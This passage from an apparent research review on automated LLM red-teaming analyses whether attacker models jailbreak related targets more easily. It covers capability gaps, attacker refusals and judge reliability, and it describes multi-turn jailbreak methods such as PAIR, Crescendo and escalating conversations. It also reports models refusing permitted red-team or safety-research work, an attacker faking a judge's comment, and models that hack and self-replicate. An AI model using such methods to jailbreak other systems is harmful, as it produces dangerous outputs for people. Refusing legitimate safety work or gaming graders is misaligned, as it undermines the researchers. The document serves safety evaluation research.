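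Ranking is a weak test here, because Mixtral is a strong enough attacker to hide any advantage the others have against models from their own family. The scores point more towards a family effect. Llama 70B outscored GPT-3.5 against both Llamas, but GPT-3.5 outscored Llama 70B against Mixtral and GPT-3.5 itself. A difference in general strength between the two attackers cannot explain that reversal. Of the four attackers, GPT-3.5 was the least effective against both Llamas and the second most effective against Mixtral.

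Every attacker is paired with every target, so differences in attacker strength and target weakness largely cancel in plain averages. Self-attacks average 1.74 points, and the other twelve pairs average 1.49. Each of the four self-attacks also scores 0.11 to 0.34 points higher than the averages for its attacker and target would predict.

Kour and colleagues tested differences between attack tactics for statistical significance, but not differences between attacker-target pairs. The published averages allow a rough check. Scores between 1 and 5 with a mean of *μ* have a variance of at most (*μ* − 1)(5 − *μ*). With 100 questions per pair, the standard error of the quarter-point difference is therefore at most about 0.08, provided the errors in different pairs are independent. The difference is about three standard errors, so the particular choice of questions probably does not explain it.

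The choice of models might explain the difference between self-attacks and other pairs. Mixtral is both the best attacker and the weakest target, and if strength and weakness multiply instead of adding, its self-attack will stand out even without a family effect. Leaving Mixtral out lowers the difference to 0.14 points, which is less than twice the largest possible standard error. But a multiplicative comparison, using the logarithm of the points above the minimum score of 1, still puts self-attacks about 35% higher than other pairs when all four models are included. Of the 24 ways to match the four attackers one-to-one with the four targets, matching each model with itself gives the highest total on either scale. If relatedness made no difference and the models were otherwise interchangeable, that would happen about 4% of the time.

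This is modest evidence for a family advantage, somewhat stronger than the paper's own conclusion suggests. However, it concerns average harm rather than the attack success rate (ASR). An average of 1.59 could come from a few fully harmful answers among many refusals, or from many answers that gave only general information with a warning. Most studies would not count the second kind of answer as a jailbreak, so the same data might show no family effect in the ASR.

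The judge is a smaller problem. GPT-3.5 scored all sixteen pairs, including those where it was the target, so any leniency towards its own answers would show up mostly as weakness in GPT-3.5 as a target. The attacker also never received the judge's scores in this tactic, so they could not influence the attack.

The grid includes only one pair of siblings, so it provides little evidence about which kind of relatedness matters. The two Llamas attacking themselves score only 0.06 points higher than the two attacking each other, after allowing for their strengths and weaknesses. Llama 70B did slightly better against Llama 13B (1.29) than Llama 13B did against itself (1.26). If models had a large advantage in exploiting their own weak points, exact copies should have outscored siblings by more. But differences this small could easily be due to chance.

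Kour and colleagues ran only this tactic on all pairs. For the other five, which included plain requests and repeated demands for a different answer, they used the same model as attacker and target whenever the tactic needed an attacker. In their strongest tactic overall, the attacker drafted five messages at each turn and continued with the one that drew the most harmful reply. This raised Mixtral's score against itself from 2.64 to 3.12 and GPT-3.5's from 1.59 to 2.17. If relatedness helps some tactics more than others, the tactics may rank differently with unrelated attackers.

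The study also found that the models easier to jailbreak were better attackers. The rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means the two orders are identical. With four models, chance would produce a correlation that high one time in six. If the pattern is real, comparing models by self-attack exaggerates the differences in their safety, even if relatedness gives no advantage, because the weakest target faces the strongest attacker. The four models' scores range from 1.26 to 2.64 when each is attacked by its own copy, but their averages across all four attackers range only from 1.26 to 2.02.

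### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). An early version of the paper covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The later version has 22 attackers, all with their refusals removed, and 29 targets. It uses four attack methods and the first 50 goals of HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. The project's code repository includes two of these methods, PAIR and Crescendo. In PAIR, the attacker rewrites a single message after each failure, and the target sees only the latest version. In Crescendo, the attacker holds a conversation with the target and escalates gradually.

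The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and the increase was roughly linear. For any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the capability gap between attacker and target:

gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

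Here k is the slope, or how quickly success rises with the gap, and b sets the level of success when the gap is zero. An attacker that answers 73% of the questions correctly has a gap of about +1 against a target that answers 50%. If they swap roles, the gap is about −1.

Panfilov and colleagues summarise the targets with a median slope of 1.73 and a b of −0.79. Putting these values into the formula gives a success rate of 31% between equals. That is hard to square with the curves for individual targets in the appendix, most of which have a positive b, typically around 1.2, or 77% success between equals. A possible explanation is that −0.79 is the gap at which attackers succeed half the time. The formula then becomes logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (gap + 0.79), and the predictions are quite different:

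| Gap | ASR if −0.79 is b | ASR if −0.79 is the gap at which ASR is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7% | 41% |
| 0 | 31% | 80% |
| +1 | 72% | 96% |

The second reading fits the individual curves better. Both readings have the same slope, which matters more than the level for studying relatedness. Each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6.

The ability gap in a self-attack is always close to zero, since attacker and target have the same ability apart from any change caused by removing the attacker's refusals. An outside attacker can be well above or below the target. If a researcher compared a model's attack on itself with an attack by an outsider one unit ahead of it, the odds of success would be 5.6 times higher for the outsider. Relatedness would then look like a serious handicap, or like a great advantage if the outsider were weaker, even if being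 from the same family had no effect.

Much smaller gaps are enough to mislead. Suppose relatedness multiplied the odds of success by 1.9, as in the second invented example. A gap of 0.37 would raise an unrelated attacker's odds by the same factor. An attacker with that gap would answer 59% of the benchmark questions if the target answered 50%, or about 85% if the target answered 80%. Unrelated attackers commonly differ from the target by this much, so a study that ignores ability could easily miss a family effect of that size or report one that does not exist.

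Comparisons involving siblings need the same correction for the capability gap between attacker and target. A larger sibling is usually more capable than a smaller one, and a successor is usually more capable than its predecessor, so either may attack well for reasons unrelated to family. Comparing a sibling with an unrelated attacker that has the same capability gap to the same target helps separate the effect of family from that of capability.

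Two attackers with equal benchmark scores can still differ in how well they persuade or follow the attack instructions, so the gap curve cannot replace a separate term for each attacker's strength. The correction is also less certain for individual targets, because 1.73 is a median and some targets have steeper or flatter curves.

The gap also complicates comparisons over time. Panfilov and colleagues predict that an attacker of fixed ability, such as a human, will become less effective as targets improve. A developer that tests each new model with the same old attacker may therefore record growing robustness only because the targets have become more capable and the attacker has not. Self-attacks avoid this problem because the attacker improves along with the target. That is a good practical reason to use them, but it does not make their success rates comparable with those of outside attackers.

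Panfilov and colleagues do not report a test comparing same-family with cross-family pairs. They show the rates for individual pairs as coloured heatmaps without printed numbers, and reading values from the colours would introduce error. The underlying data could support a good test because the attackers vary in ability within families as well as between them. One could fit the gap curve with a term for each attacker and each target, then check whether same-family pairs lie above or below the prediction.

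Because these attackers no longer refuse, such a test would mainly measure the effects of shared weaknesses and self-knowledge. A developer using an ordinary attacker might still get an unusually low attack success rate.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used newer models and left the attackers' safety training in place. For each of 70 harmful goals, four reasoning models received the goal and general guidance on attacking, and each then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets. The target saw the whole conversation but not the attacker's planning. This produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 answers.

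Each attacker shared a model family with one of the targets. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked itself, DeepSeek-R1 attacked DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 Mini attacked Grok 3, and Qwen3 235B attacked Qwen3 30B. The other five targets, from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, shared no family with any attacker. The table gives each attacker's results across all nine targets. A goal counts as a success if any target gave at least one answer with the maximum harm score, 5 on a scale of 0 to 5.

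| Attacker | Relative among the targets | Goals with a success | Refusals in the targets' 6,300 answers | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 1,236 (20%) | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Grok 3 | 61 of 70 (87%) | 1,014 (16%) | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | itself | 50 of 70 (71%) | 801 (13%) | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 30B | 9 of 70 (13%) | 2,003 (32%) | 0.55 |

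Hagendorff and colleagues report a headline success rate of 97.14%. They count a goal as successful if any of the 36 attacker-target pairs succeeded on it, which happened for 68 of the 70 goals. The figure is an upper limit for every pair and gives almost no information about a typical one. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet gave an answer with the maximum score on only 2 of the 70 goals across all four attackers, so no attacker can have succeeded against it on more than 2.9% of the goals.

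Rates per answer are far lower. In the cybercrime category, which had the most successes, 7.9% of all answers received the maximum score, compared with 2.3% in the drugs category, which had the fewest. These figures understate the danger because the attackers usually began with harmless conversation, so many early answers were replies to messages that didn't ask for anything harmful.

The ranking of the attackers also depends on the measure. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more goals than Grok 3 Mini, but Grok 3 Mini had the higher average score. After a success, DeepSeek-R1 often stopped asking for harmful details, either because its own safety training took over or because it began to summarise what it had learned. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and stopped asking questions, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more. This persistence raises an average over ten turns but not the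 highest score in a conversation. A test for a family effect should therefore use the highest score, because with an average, an attacker's habits may look like success in breaking the target.

The three weakest targets each had a model from their own family among the attackers, which at first sight suggests that same-family attackers have an advantage. DeepSeek-V3 failed on 90% of goals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B each failed on 71%. GPT-4o, which had no relative among the attackers, failed on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Llama 3.1 70B on 33%.

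But these rates combine the successes of all four attackers, and at least one of the three relatives contributed little. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 9 goals across all nine targets, so it accounts for at most 9 of the 50 goals on which Qwen3 30B was jailbroken. The other three attackers, all unrelated to Qwen3 30B, must have jailbroken it on at least 41 goals between them, so Qwen3 30B was a weak target even against unrelated models. The same may be true of DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest share of maximum scores (4.28%) when the researchers gave each target the harmful requests directly.

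The study's preprint, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), also describes individual attacker-target pairs, averaging the highest harm score reached on each goal. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini all had high averages against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, often above 4.5. Two of these nine combinations are same-family pairs. GPT-4o was vulnerable even though none of the attackers came from its family.

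That pattern suggests that attacker strength and target weakness matter more than relatedness, but it does not rule out a moderate family effect. Averages above 4.5 are so close to the maximum of 5 that an additional advantage would be hard to detect. Testing for a family effect would require the success rate for each of the 36 pairs. If those rates were all near 50%, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.14 on the logit scale, less than half that of the two-by-two example with 50 goals. In practice the standard error would be larger, because attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet and attacks by Qwen3 235B so rarely succeeded.

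The judges were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker, and GPT-4.1 is related to two other targets, GPT-4o and o4-mini. This overlap should have little influence on the family effect, because the same three models judged every pair. Hagendorff and colleagues report the average of the three scores, which can reach 5 only if all three judges give a 5, so any one judge could prevent a success but could not create one alone.

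The judges agreed well on how answers ranked but only moderately on exact scores (chance-corrected agreement was about 0.52), which matters because success depends on one exact score. The researchers also scored 100 answers themselves, and their averages closely matched the judges'. This is good evidence for the scale as a whole, but a random sample of 100 would contain few answers with the maximum score. In the preprint, the researchers rescored the answers from one part of the experiment on another group's more lenient scale, and the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%.

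Grok 3 wrote the goals, and the researchers then checked them by hand. Because Grok 3 was also a target and Grok 3 Mini an attacker, the goals might have favored that family. In the main experiment, each goal appeared only in the attacker's instructions, so the targets did not see its text. If Grok 3's wording made the goals easier for Grok 3 Mini to work with, Grok 3 Mini would do better against all nine targets, which would count as attacker strength rather than a family effect. A family effect could still arise if Grok 3 tended to suggest topics that it would discuss itself and that Grok 3 Mini could approach effectively. Goals from a source outside all the tested families would remove this doubt.

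The experiment also shows how much attackers from one family can differ. In a control run with ten goals, DeepSeek-V3 attacked all nine targets, including itself, under the same instructions as the reasoning models. It got the maximum harm score in only 4 of 900 answers and averaged 0.89, compared with 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1 in the main experiment. DeepSeek built both models from the same base, so their pre-training cannot explain the difference. Hagendorff and colleagues attribute it to R1's reasoning. Anyone who tested V3 by having it attack a copy of itself would probably have concluded that it was robust, although it was the weakest target in the study.

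The target's instructions also affect the scores. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten goals, the researchers added a reminder to each incoming message that told the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. The average of the highest scores fell from 4.02 to 2.55. Kour and colleagues gave their targets no system prompt, and Hagendorff and colleagues used a one-line prompt in the main experiment. If a study tested related and unrelated attackers against differently instructed copies of a target, the instructions alone could produce a large difference.

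Qwen3 235B failed for different reasons than the other attackers. It often announced the questions it was going to ask or explained its strategy, despite instructions not to, which gave the targets a chance to recognise the attack. It also sometimes confused its role with the defender's and moved the conversation to safe topics to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. The targets refused more often with Qwen3 235B than with any other attacker, but some of the low scores came from conversations in which it wasn't attempting a jailbreak.

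The capability gap does not predict this failure. Qwen3 235B has almost eight times as many parameters as Qwen3 30B, so one would expect it to be the better model and therefore a strong attacker. Panfilov and colleagues' curve describes attackers that had been fine-tuned to comply, so it need not hold for one that loses track of its task. Role confusion would be a family effect only if it happened more often with related targets, and Qwen3 235B did badly against all nine targets. But the result is just as misleading for someone who tests only within the family, because the larger model's failures would make Qwen3 30B look robust.

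## Attackers that refuse to attack

In a same-family pair, the same refusal training affects both models. It makes the target refuse harmful requests, which is the property being tested, but it also makes the attacker refuse to write the attack, which usually counts as a failed attack. Harm is easier for the attacker to recognise because its instructions normally state the harmful goal plainly, while the target sees only a disguised version. Training that improves recognition of plainly worded harm can therefore make the attacker refuse much more often while doing little to help the target resist disguised requests.

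Suppose a developer retrains a model and repeats a test in which the model attacks itself. Before the retraining, the attacker declines 10% of goals and succeeds on 50% of the rest. Afterwards, it declines 50% and succeeds on 45% of the rest. The measured success rate over all goals halves, from 45% to 22.5%, although the target has become only slightly harder to jailbreak.

Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, describe two forms of refusal, both from Llama-3.3-70B. In one, which can happen on any turn, the model declines outright and ignores the required output format, so the attack program cannot continue. In the other, the model follows the format but writes no real attack, and the attacker and target may then talk at length without any jailbreak attempt. Software that searches for stock refusal phrases would miss the second form.

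### The arithmetic of refusal

If a declined goal counts as a failure, then

measured success = (1 − refusal share) × success when an attack is made

An invented example compares a sibling of the target with an outsider:

| Attacker | Goals declined | Success on the rest | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Outsider | 5% | 35% | 33% |

The sibling succeeds more often on the goals it attempts, but its measured success rate is lower. With these success rates, the ranking reverses whenever the sibling declines more than about a third of the goals.

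Repeated attempts reduce the effect of refusals only if the refusals are random. An attacker that succeeds in 20% of the attacks it makes, with ten independent attempts per goal, would succeed at least once on 89% of goals if it never refused. If it declines 40% of attempts at random, the figure falls to 72%. If it declines the same 40% of goals every time, the figure falls to 54%, and more attempts could never raise it above 60%.

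Rahman and colleagues provide a real example of such a ceiling. They built a multi-turn attack program and tried several models as the attacker, but only Qwen-3 models consistently complied. Llama-3.3-70B, released in late 2024, produced a usable attack on just 16 of 100 goals when the target was Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from the same family. With this attacker, the measured success rate could not have exceeded 16%. The Qwen-3 attackers jailbroke the same target on 84% of the goals.

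This is a severe handicap, but it does not look like a family effect, because Llama-3.3-70B was a poor attacker against every target. It produced usable attacks on 21% of goals against Phi-3.5-mini and 17% against Qwen3-8B, both from other model families. With 100 goals per target, the differences between targets are well within chance.

An attacker that refuses the same share of goals against every target can still distort the additive model's estimate of the family effect g. In the next invented example, both attackers succeed in 80% of the attacks they make on target A and 30% of those they make on target B. Being related to the target makes no difference to an attacker's success, but attacker A declines 40% of goals against either target.

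| Measured success | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker A** | 48% | 18% |
| **Attacker B** | 80% | 30% |

The formula for g gives −0.40, an odds ratio of 0.67, so relatedness appears to hinder attacks. The error arises because multiplying a success rate by 0.6 lowers its logit more when the rate is high. If target A had been the more robust of the two, the same refusals would have made relatedness falsely appear to help.

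Using the logarithm of the success rate instead of the logit removes this particular error, since 48 × 30 equals 18 × 80. A more informative solution is to fit two models, each with its own family effect, one for whether the attacker attacks and one for whether its attacks succeed.

### Refusals as a confound

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) calls attacker refusal an underreported confound in automated red teaming. In preliminary runs, the 2023 model GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 10,700 attack examples to serve as the attacker.

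The main experiment, from March 2026, had three targets: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker held one conversation of up to ten rounds with each target on each of five goals. The three targets also served as judges, and an answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least two of them scored it 4 or 5 out of 5. If the attacker declined to write a message, the program recorded a refusal and moved on to the next round without contacting the target.

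The attacker succeeded in 4 of the 15 conversations: two of five with Claude and one of five with each of the others. Despite its fine-tuning, it also refused three times, all against Gemini, twice in one conversation and once in another. Owiredu-Ashley rightly warns that Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other two, so its measured resistance is partly due to the attacker's failure to attack.

Refusals probably took up a smaller share of the attack turns than the paper suggests. It counts 3 refusals in Gemini's 10 possible attack turns, but its average of 8.2 rounds per conversation implies 41 rounds across the five conversations, which would put refusals at about 7%. All four jailbreaks in the experiment came in the first two rounds, so losing a few rounds matters little unless they came early. At most, the two affected conversations would have become jailbreaks, raising Gemini's rate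 from one in five to three in five. With or without that correction, one conversation per goal and target is too little data to rank the three models.

All three refusals involved Gemini as the target. Owiredu-Ashley tentatively suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. If so, the refusal share depends on the pair of models as well as on the attacker. Related models may refuse in similar words, so the trigger could be stronger within a family, and attacker refusal would then be a real family effect. These three refusals are not enough to test this, because they all came from a Llama attacker against one unrelated target.

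### Refusals that build up during a conversation

A larger experiment with a self-attack is consistent with the same idea but doesn't prove it. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) extended 466 risky medical questions into four-turn conversations. The first turn was the question, and an attacker wrote the other three. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was attacked by a copy of itself in one condition and by GPT-4o-mini in the other. The table gives the share of the target's answers that GPT-4o-mini, the judge in both conditions, scored as unsafe.

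| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini attacks: unsafe answers | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| The copy attacks: unsafe answers | 32.8% | 49.4% | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| The copy's refusals to attack | – | 7.9% | 32.2% | 53.9% |

GPT-4o-mini never refused to attack. The copy's refusals rose steeply, which is consistent with the target's answers triggering them, but the copy could also have been refusing because the conversation became more explicit. Having Claude attack a different model would help separate these explanations, but Sheoran and Hao did not test this.

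The simple formula does not apply to these results, because a refusal did not end the attempt. The software could not detect refusals, so it passed them to the target as if a patient had written them. The target then answered, and the judge scored the answer. By turn 4, more than half of the copy's messages were refusals, so the 33.7% covers responses to both attacks and refusals.

Sheoran and Hao regard only turn 2 as clean, but it still includes 37 refusals by the attacker. The success rate on real attacks was between 45%, if all of those refusals drew unsafe answers, and 54%, if none did. Both figures are well above GPT-4o-mini's 28.3%.

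The self-attack has a striking advantage, but attacker strength may explain it. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and Sonnet 4.5 is much more capable. The difference at turn 2 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5. On the median curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, a capability gap of only about 0.5 would produce the same ratio. GPT-4o-mini's messages were also crude. In its attacks on another target, about half of its messages at turn 2 merely restated the request. A comparison with an outside attacker as capable as Sonnet 4.5 would be more informative.

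### *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*

The best-known measurements of self-attacks come from Scale AI. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) got refusal-trained models to act as attackers, then had them attack other models and copies of themselves. The paper appeared in February, and a revision in May added newer models, but all of the models are now several generations old.

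For the self-attacks, the researchers chose 50 goals from HarmBench, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and other crimes. Each attacker had up to ten cycles per goal, so the success rates are per goal and close to a best-of-ten measure. In each cycle, the attacker planned an attack using strategies it chose itself, held a short conversation with the target and reviewed the result. It could see its earlier failures throughout. OpenAI's o3 was the final judge.

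Over 12 months of model releases, self-attack success rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% each for Gemini and OpenAI models (apparently percentage points). Kritz and colleagues call this a growing vulnerability, but add that a low self-attack rate can mean either a robust target or a weak attacker. The rise is ambiguous too, because later models may have been weaker targets, better attackers, or easier to persuade to attack.

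The appendix shows that weak attacking at least partly explains the OpenAI results. In an early experiment, five models attacked GPT-4o on 50 HarmBench goals with the same limits on cycles and turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on nearly all the goals. GPT-4o did far worse against a copy of itself. It readily agreed to attack, but its attacks were poor, so the self-attack alone would have made GPT-4o seem fairly robust. A rise measured from that starting point partly reflects OpenAI's later models being better attackers.

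General ability probably doesn't explain everything, because the capability gap between attacker and target in a self-attack stays near zero as models improve. But a model's willingness to attack and its understanding of the task could both change between releases.

Other comparisons in the paper show no sign of a large advantage for attackers from the target's own family. o3 was the most successful of six attackers against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeding on 60.5% of 200 goals. The other five included Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. o3 was also the most successful attacker against o4-mini, a fellow OpenAI model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind. The simplest reading is that o3 was a strong attacker against both targets.

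These rates should not be compared with the self-attack trend, because the attackers in the 200-goal experiment had up to 90 cycles per goal, while the self-attacks had ten. Attackers that failed with their own strategies then tried eight more written by human red-teamers, with up to ten cycles for each.

### Which models would not or could not attack

Two of the models Kritz and colleagues tried were unusable as attackers. One was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused at a very high rate and, when it did agree, often went back to refusing a few turns later. The October version took part, although it needed more persuasion than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Attacker refusal can thus change a great deal between releases four months apart. Scale AI's own summary, *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, gives the same contrast.

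DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning showed that it mistook the harmful goal for a request addressed to itself and declined it. R1 was a strong attacker under Hagendorff and colleagues' instructions, so its failure here was not a fixed property of the model. Kritz and colleagues developed their persuasion on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reused it on every other model. They note that the DeepSeek and GPT models might have been better attackers with tailored versions, and therefore treat their results as lower bounds. Reusing the same persuasion could also bias comparisons between developers in Claude's favour.

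The timing of a refusal also matters. The model o3 refused too, but mostly after the target had answered, when the attempt was complete. The other attackers usually refused while planning, and the program prompted them to resume. The self-attack trend leaves out both unusable models, so it covers only models that agreed to attack. If a developer's next model refused to attack at all, the trend would not show a decline.

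Errors in self-scoring can lower measured success in much the same way as refusals. After each cycle, the attacker read a report from a GPT-4o judge and then graded its own attempt out of 5. It stopped if it gave itself full marks and saw no room for improvement, so it could lose the remaining cycles by overrating a weak answer. Underrating a good answer only led to extra cycles.

Kritz and colleagues added a separate judge, whose verdicts the attacker never saw, to catch false successes. The judge's instructions also covered a rare form of cheating in which the attacker faked a comment from a judge.

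### Do current models still refuse the role?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed and varies with what the attacker has to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more than half the time by the end of Sheoran and Hao's medical conversations, but Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same generation, wrote all the attacks in Dingeto and Leeney's study of prompt injection. Rahman and colleagues reported in October 2026 that most instruction-tuned models they tried still refused, but they gave figures only for Llama-3.3-70B, which was almost two years old. They used a current model, GPT-5.5, only as a target.

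At least one line of models now refuses related tasks less often. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether models sabotage safety research when they work as research assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research at all. In a later round of 297 scenarios, described in UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview hardly ever refused. Since Sonnet 4.5 often refused both to attack and to help with safety research, its successors may also be more willing attackers. This is only a guess, because helping with safety research does not normally require a model to talk another into giving harmful answers.

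Models still often refuse offensive tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether models could break into computers and set up working copies of language models there, and refusal rates varied considerably between models and experiments. In one experiment, 7% of all runs ended with a working copy, compared with 19% of runs without a refusal, which implies that the model refused in roughly three runs out of five. In another, the figures were 72% and 81%, which implies refusals in about one run in ten.

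None of these studies used a model of the GPT-6 or Fable 5 generation as the attacker, so it is still unknown how often the newest models would refuse to jailbreak models from their own family. A developer can easily measure this for its own models by counting the attacker's refusals before looking at any success rate.

### What each remedy distorts

The mildest remedy is to keep every goal in the score and report the refusal rate alongside it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for agents attempting the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, counting refused runs as failures. In the invented example, the sibling would have 30% success with 40% refused, and the outsider 33% with 5% refused. Readers could then calculate how often each attacker succeeded on the goals it didn't refuse.

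The method depends on accurate refusal labels. *Beyond Success Rate* counts a message as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase of apology, inability or policy and uses no tool, or if the provider's filter blocks it. A polite, empty attack of the kind Rahman and colleagues describe would not count as a refusal under this test. The software in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) made the opposite error, recording some server errors from Anthropic, including overload messages, as refusals. This kind of error affects one developer's models more than another's, so it can distort a comparison between families.

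Scoring only the goals each attacker attempted gives the sibling 50% and the outsider 35%. This is correct if the declined goals are no harder than the others, which is doubtful. For example, suppose a test has 60 mild goals and 40 severe ones, and two equally skilled attackers would each succeed on 50% of the mild goals and 10% of the severe ones. If one attacker tries every goal, it scores 34%. If the other declines the severe goals, it scores 50% on its attempts.

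The bias is likely to be worst within a family, because the same training determines which goals the attacker refuses and which the target resists most strongly. Counting refusals as failures therefore understates a related attacker's strength, while ignoring them probably overstates it. In the first example, the sibling's success rate on all goals would lie between 30% and 50% and the outsider's between 33% and 35%, so the results do not show which attacker is stronger. Scoring both on the goals that both attempted is fairer, but it does not measure how they would perform on the goals that either refused.

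Nicola Franco's *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports results with and without cases where the *target* declined to reply. With a method that searches through many versions of an attack, Opus 4.8 failed on 8.5% of goals and Fable 5 on 5.0%. Among prompts that the models answered, the rates were closer, at 10.1% and 9.7%, because Fable 5 gave no reply much more often. The adjustment helps to explain why the models differ, but it excludes cases where the target defended itself by declining, whereas dropping an attacker's refusals excludes only cases where the target did nothing.

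**Using an attacker without refusal training.** Franco did this with open-weight Qwen models that no longer refused requests, and Panfilov and colleagues also took this approach. Of these remedies, only this one produces attacks on goals that an ordinary attacker would decline.

It can also change the attacker in other ways. Owiredu-Ashley's model was trained on single messages, and in early runs of up to 30 turns it stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 and began thanking the target for its insights. Shorter conversations and a firmer instruction reduced the problem, but the three refusals against Gemini show that some of the original training survived. An attacker weakened in this way would make other models in its family look robust because it attacks poorly, even when it doesn't refuse.

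Outside researchers usually cannot fine-tune a closed model to remove its refusals, because that requires the weights or a service that permits such training. They can instead persuade the model to attack, as Kritz and colleagues did, or use an open-weight model from another family, as Franco did for Anthropic's models. The second option avoids refusals, but the attacker and target are no longer from the same family, and the results depend on which open model is available. Franco switched from a Qwen3 attacker to a Qwen3.8 one before testing Fable 5.1, so the change of attacker may explain some of Fable 5.1's higher measured failure rate (8.2%, against 2.7% for Fable 5).

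## Weaknesses that related models share

Even an attacker that no longer refuses may do better against related models than an unrelated attacker would, if related models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Shared pre-training data could cause this by giving two models the same uneven abilities. For example, if both can follow requests in a rare language but almost all of their refusal training was in English, both may answer requests in that language that they would refuse in English. Shared refusal data could leave the same gaps in what two models recognise as harmful. A distilled model could learn how its teacher interprets requests as well as its style of answering.

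Most of the evidence concerns the transfer of finished attacks from one model to another, but a sibling used as an attacker must also come up with the attack. Some of the best-known attacks are nearly meaningless strings of characters, which a program finds by searching with access to the model's weights. Such a string may jailbreak two siblings even though neither would ever write it. An attacker that reads the target's answers and adapts can also succeed against a model whose weaknesses it does not share. The shared-weakness explanation therefore requires transfer between siblings, but transfer alone does not establish it. The explanation also requires that a model tends to write attacks that exploit its own weaknesses.

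### Similar representations and transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured jailbreak transfer among 20 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2024, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how much it helped with the original harmful request.

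A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten. Sampling only one answer would have been unreliable, because the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

Angell and colleagues tested 20 models, which form 380 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, they measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, counting a highest score of at least 0.5 as a success. Their statistic, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the prompts, so a target does not get a high value just because it is weak against prompts in general.

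The researchers then compared these values with how similarly the two models represent text. A language model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts that it treats alike get lists that lie close together. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 nearest other prompts, once in each model. They drew a link from every prompt to each of its neighbours and calculated

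overlap = links found in both models / links found in at least one model

The invented example below has four prompts and only one neighbour for each.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Bicycle repair | Bicycle race | Bread recipe |
| Bicycle race | Bicycle repair | Bicycle repair |

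Model A groups bicycle repair with the other bicycle prompt, while model B groups it with another set of instructions. Three links appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. This is lower than the 75% of neighbours the models share because each mismatch counts as two links, one from each model. In the real measurement, an overlap of 0.28 means that two models share about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours on average, compared with about one by chance.

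Pairs with high overlap always had good transfer, but so did some pairs with low overlap, perhaps because certain strategies work on almost every model. Overlap and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of each pair, so the 380 pairs provide only 190 distinct values, and each model contributes to 19 of them.

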